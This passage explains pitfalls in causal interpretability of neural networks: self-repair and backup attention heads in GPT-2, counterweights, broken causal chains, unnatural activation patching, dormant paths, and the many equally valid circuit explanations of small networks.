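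Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that a single measurement can miss much of a head's effect. Restoring one of the three main heads raised the right name's lead by 2.575, more than restoring any other head did, but removing the same head lowered it by only 0.294. The difference, 2.281, comes from how the head interacts with the rest of the model. The two tests' rankings of a model's heads had a correlation of 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the two inputs differ in one word, but as low as 0.15 for the task with names in a larger version of GPT-2.

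The same study complicates the idea of a backup. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like the main ones, yet the effects of three of these four hardly changed when the main heads were missing. Other backup heads responded more. One head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from lowering the right name's lead by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. These results are compatible with the rise that Gong and colleagues measured, which is a total for all eight heads.

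The effect of a whole group of heads can also reverse, depending on whether other heads are intact. Researchers had identified 26 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads as the circuit, or part of the network, that carries out this task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the activations of those 26 lowered the right name's lead by 4.75, while replacing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the lead by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit's activations are replaced, which no list of the heads' separate effects would show.

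### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that when a later component seems to compensate for a removed one, it usually does nothing new in response to the loss. Suppose one unit adds 5 to the score for the right answer, and a later unit always subtracts 0.6 for every point the first one adds. The score is 5 − 3 = 2. If we remove the first unit, both contributions become zero, so the score falls by only 2. Because the removed unit was contributing 5, the later unit seems to have restored 3 points, although it followed the same rule throughout.

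In both cases, removing a unit changes the output less than its direct contribution would suggest, but the two results mean different things. In the network with a spare unit, removal hides a real cause. In the counterweight network, removal correctly measures the first unit's total effect, which is 2, and it would be wrong to expect a fall of 5.

To distinguish a backup from a counterweight, Ahmad and colleagues changed the first component's activation gradually. A backup that switches on should stay at its usual level until the loss is large enough, while a counterweight should respond in proportion to the change. They tested four language models on judging statements true or false, and measured 81 later directions. Of these, 68 responded reliably and roughly linearly, with 52 opposing the first component and 16 reinforcing it. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the response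 at settings in between, with a typical error of 9 per cent of the range.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that this explains self-repair in general, but their evidence is narrower. They studied one kind of question and chose directions whose weights linked them to words such as "true" and "false". In GPT-2's task with names, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, so other explanations remain possible.

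It remains unclear how common compensation is. Gong and colleagues tested their method on eight models other than GPT-2. In all eight, adding the heads it selected to an incomplete circuit helped more than adding random heads, but the selected heads did better than the next most likely heads of the same type in only five. In a separate test, the growth in a head's effect correlated only weakly with how much of the repair it carried out (0.123 on average). Compensation therefore occurs in several families of models, but researchers have mostly studied tasks where they expected to find it, so their results do not give a general rate.

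### The hiker and the boulder

Lewis's chains of dependence also raise a problem, because dependence can hold at each step of a chain but not from its first event to its last. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking. But it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive, since the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved.

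A network can have the same structure. Let unit b copy unit a, and let the output be y = 1 − a + b. When a is 1, b is 1 and the output is 1. If we set a to 0, b becomes 0 and the output is still 1. But if we set b to 0 and leave a at 1, the output falls to 0. An investigator who keeps only components that affect the output will keep b and discard a, although a determines b's value.

Mueller re-examined an earlier map of the features involved when Pythia-70M continues a numbered list. The map included only features that affected the next word. One of them, a feature for "the next item in a sequence", had no apparent cause. Mueller repeated the search, but measured effects on that feature instead of on the next word. In the new map, features for particular numbers fed into features for lists of numbers, which fed into features for increasing sequences.

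Mueller therefore recommends treating each link in such a map as a claim about two neighbouring components only. Two consecutive links support a claim about the whole chain under special conditions, for example if the first component affects the output entirely through the second and can bring about every state of the second. A layer's complete state can be a bottleneck of this kind, but a single neuron or attention head rarely is. A map that kept every local link would miss nothing, but it would soon become too large to understand.

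### Activations that no input produces

An intervention may also put a network into a state it would never otherwise reach. Suppose the activations of two neurons, plotted against each other, always lie on a circle, and their average is the centre. Replacing each activation with its average then gives the later layers a combination that no input produces. If the output changes, the cause may be the unusual state rather than the loss of the information the neurons carried.

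Ahmad and colleagues offer a way to measure how far a replacement goes. Let a be the component's activation on the actual input, a′ its activation on a contrasting input, m the midpoint between them and v the replacement. Then

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

The scale gives +1 for the original activation, −1 for the contrasting one and 0 for the midpoint. The unit from the previous section had an activation of 10 after singular nouns and 8 after plural ones. Replacing it with its average of 9 gives 0, but setting it to zero gives −9, far outside the range between the two inputs. Using the average can also give an extreme value when the two activations are close together. If they were 12.1 and 12.0 and the average were still 9, the result would be −61.

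One reply is to choose replacements between −1 and +1, which keeps each component within its usual range but does not guarantee a natural combination of values. In the network with a spare unit, 0 and 1 are ordinary values for both units, but no input makes a equal 0 while b equals 1. If we refused to learn from unnatural combinations, we could never separate the effects of the two units.

Mueller replies that such replacements, though not fully principled, are still a practical way to show that an output depends on a component. This is convincing for the small network, because its output follows one simple rule whatever the values of a and b. But in a trained model, the later layers may handle unfamiliar states in ways that have little to do with their normal operation. An effect that appears only with extreme replacements is therefore weak evidence about what the component normally does.

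### Waking an inactive path

Patching a direction may change the output through a path that is dormant in ordinary use, a more specific problem that Makelov and colleagues described in 2023. Suppose that a layer's state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 after singular nouns and 0 after plural ones, but the later layers don't use it. The second is 0 on every input, but the later layers would add four times its value to the score for "is". The model's output of "is" or "are" depends on another route.

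An investigator now patches the direction that averages the two numbers. The average is 0.5 after a singular noun and 0 after a plural one. Raising the average to 0.5 after a plural noun, while leaving the difference between the numbers unchanged, turns the state (0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5). The score for "is" rises by 2 because the second number is no longer zero, as it normally is after both singular and plural nouns. The first number carries the information about grammatical number but has no effect on the score, so the investigator would be wrong to conclude that the model stores grammatical number in this direction and uses it.

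One check is to patch the whole state, which turns (0, 0) into (1, 0) and leaves the score unchanged because the second number is still zero. When patching part of a state has a larger effect than patching all of it, the investigator should suspect that the partial patch has activated an otherwise inactive path.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, whose method for finding directions was one target of the criticism, replied in 2024. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), Wu and colleagues argued, among other things, that the explanations their method produces still allow people to predict and control the model. In our example, the patch reliably pushes the model towards "is", which may be enough for someone who wants to steer it. But it does not explain why the model chooses "is" when nobody intervenes, because the second number is then always zero.

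### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation of a network may pass every test. Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks and listed all the explanations that met the field's usual standards. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three units each, computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several procedures compute this function. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first is 1, then whether only the second is.

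The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is deleted. They found 85 perfect ones. They then tried to interpret the units of each circuit as logical operations and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

This can happen with a single unit. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. If we count any activation above 0.25 as "on", the unit computes "or" for every input, but if we count only activations above 0.75, it computes "and" for every input.

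Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate procedures and searched for places where the network might carry them out. To test a match, they swapped activations between runs and checked whether the output changed as it would under that procedure. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both procedures, so interventions did not single out one explanation here either.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network, from a median of 38 interpreted circuits with two units in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, but did not reduce it to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These networks are far simpler than language models, and no one can list every explanation of a language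 model to see whether the same thing happens.

Sutter and colleagues proved more generally in 2025 that, under mild assumptions, any network can match any procedure if the translation between the network's activations and the procedure's steps can be arbitrarily complicated. The translation can then in effect carry out the procedure itself. A perfect match is therefore informative only if the investigator limits which translations are allowed and can justify the limit.

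Some of the rival explanations are less opposed than they seem. In the network with a spare unit, a circuit that contains only a gives the right output, and so does one that contains only b. These circuits conflict only if each is taken to be the whole mechanism, and the regularity a ∨ b ↔ y includes both. Redundancy cannot explain all the rivals, however, because some disagree about whether a single unit computes "and" or "or".

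Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. A pragmatist can accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the network well enough for their purpose. Someone who wants a single answer might prefer the smallest circuit, but in their experiments this criterion did not identify a single circuit, and having one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. A stricter standard would require an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states, or to give a causal reason for leaving some out.

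Joshi and colleagues suggest a more modest aim. Evidence usually leaves a class of explanations that the available tests cannot tell apart, and researchers should claim only what those explanations have in common. For the unit with three levels of activation, they could claim that its activation rises with the number of inputs that are 1. To claim that it computes "and", they would need evidence that the rest of the network treats 0.5 the same as 0.
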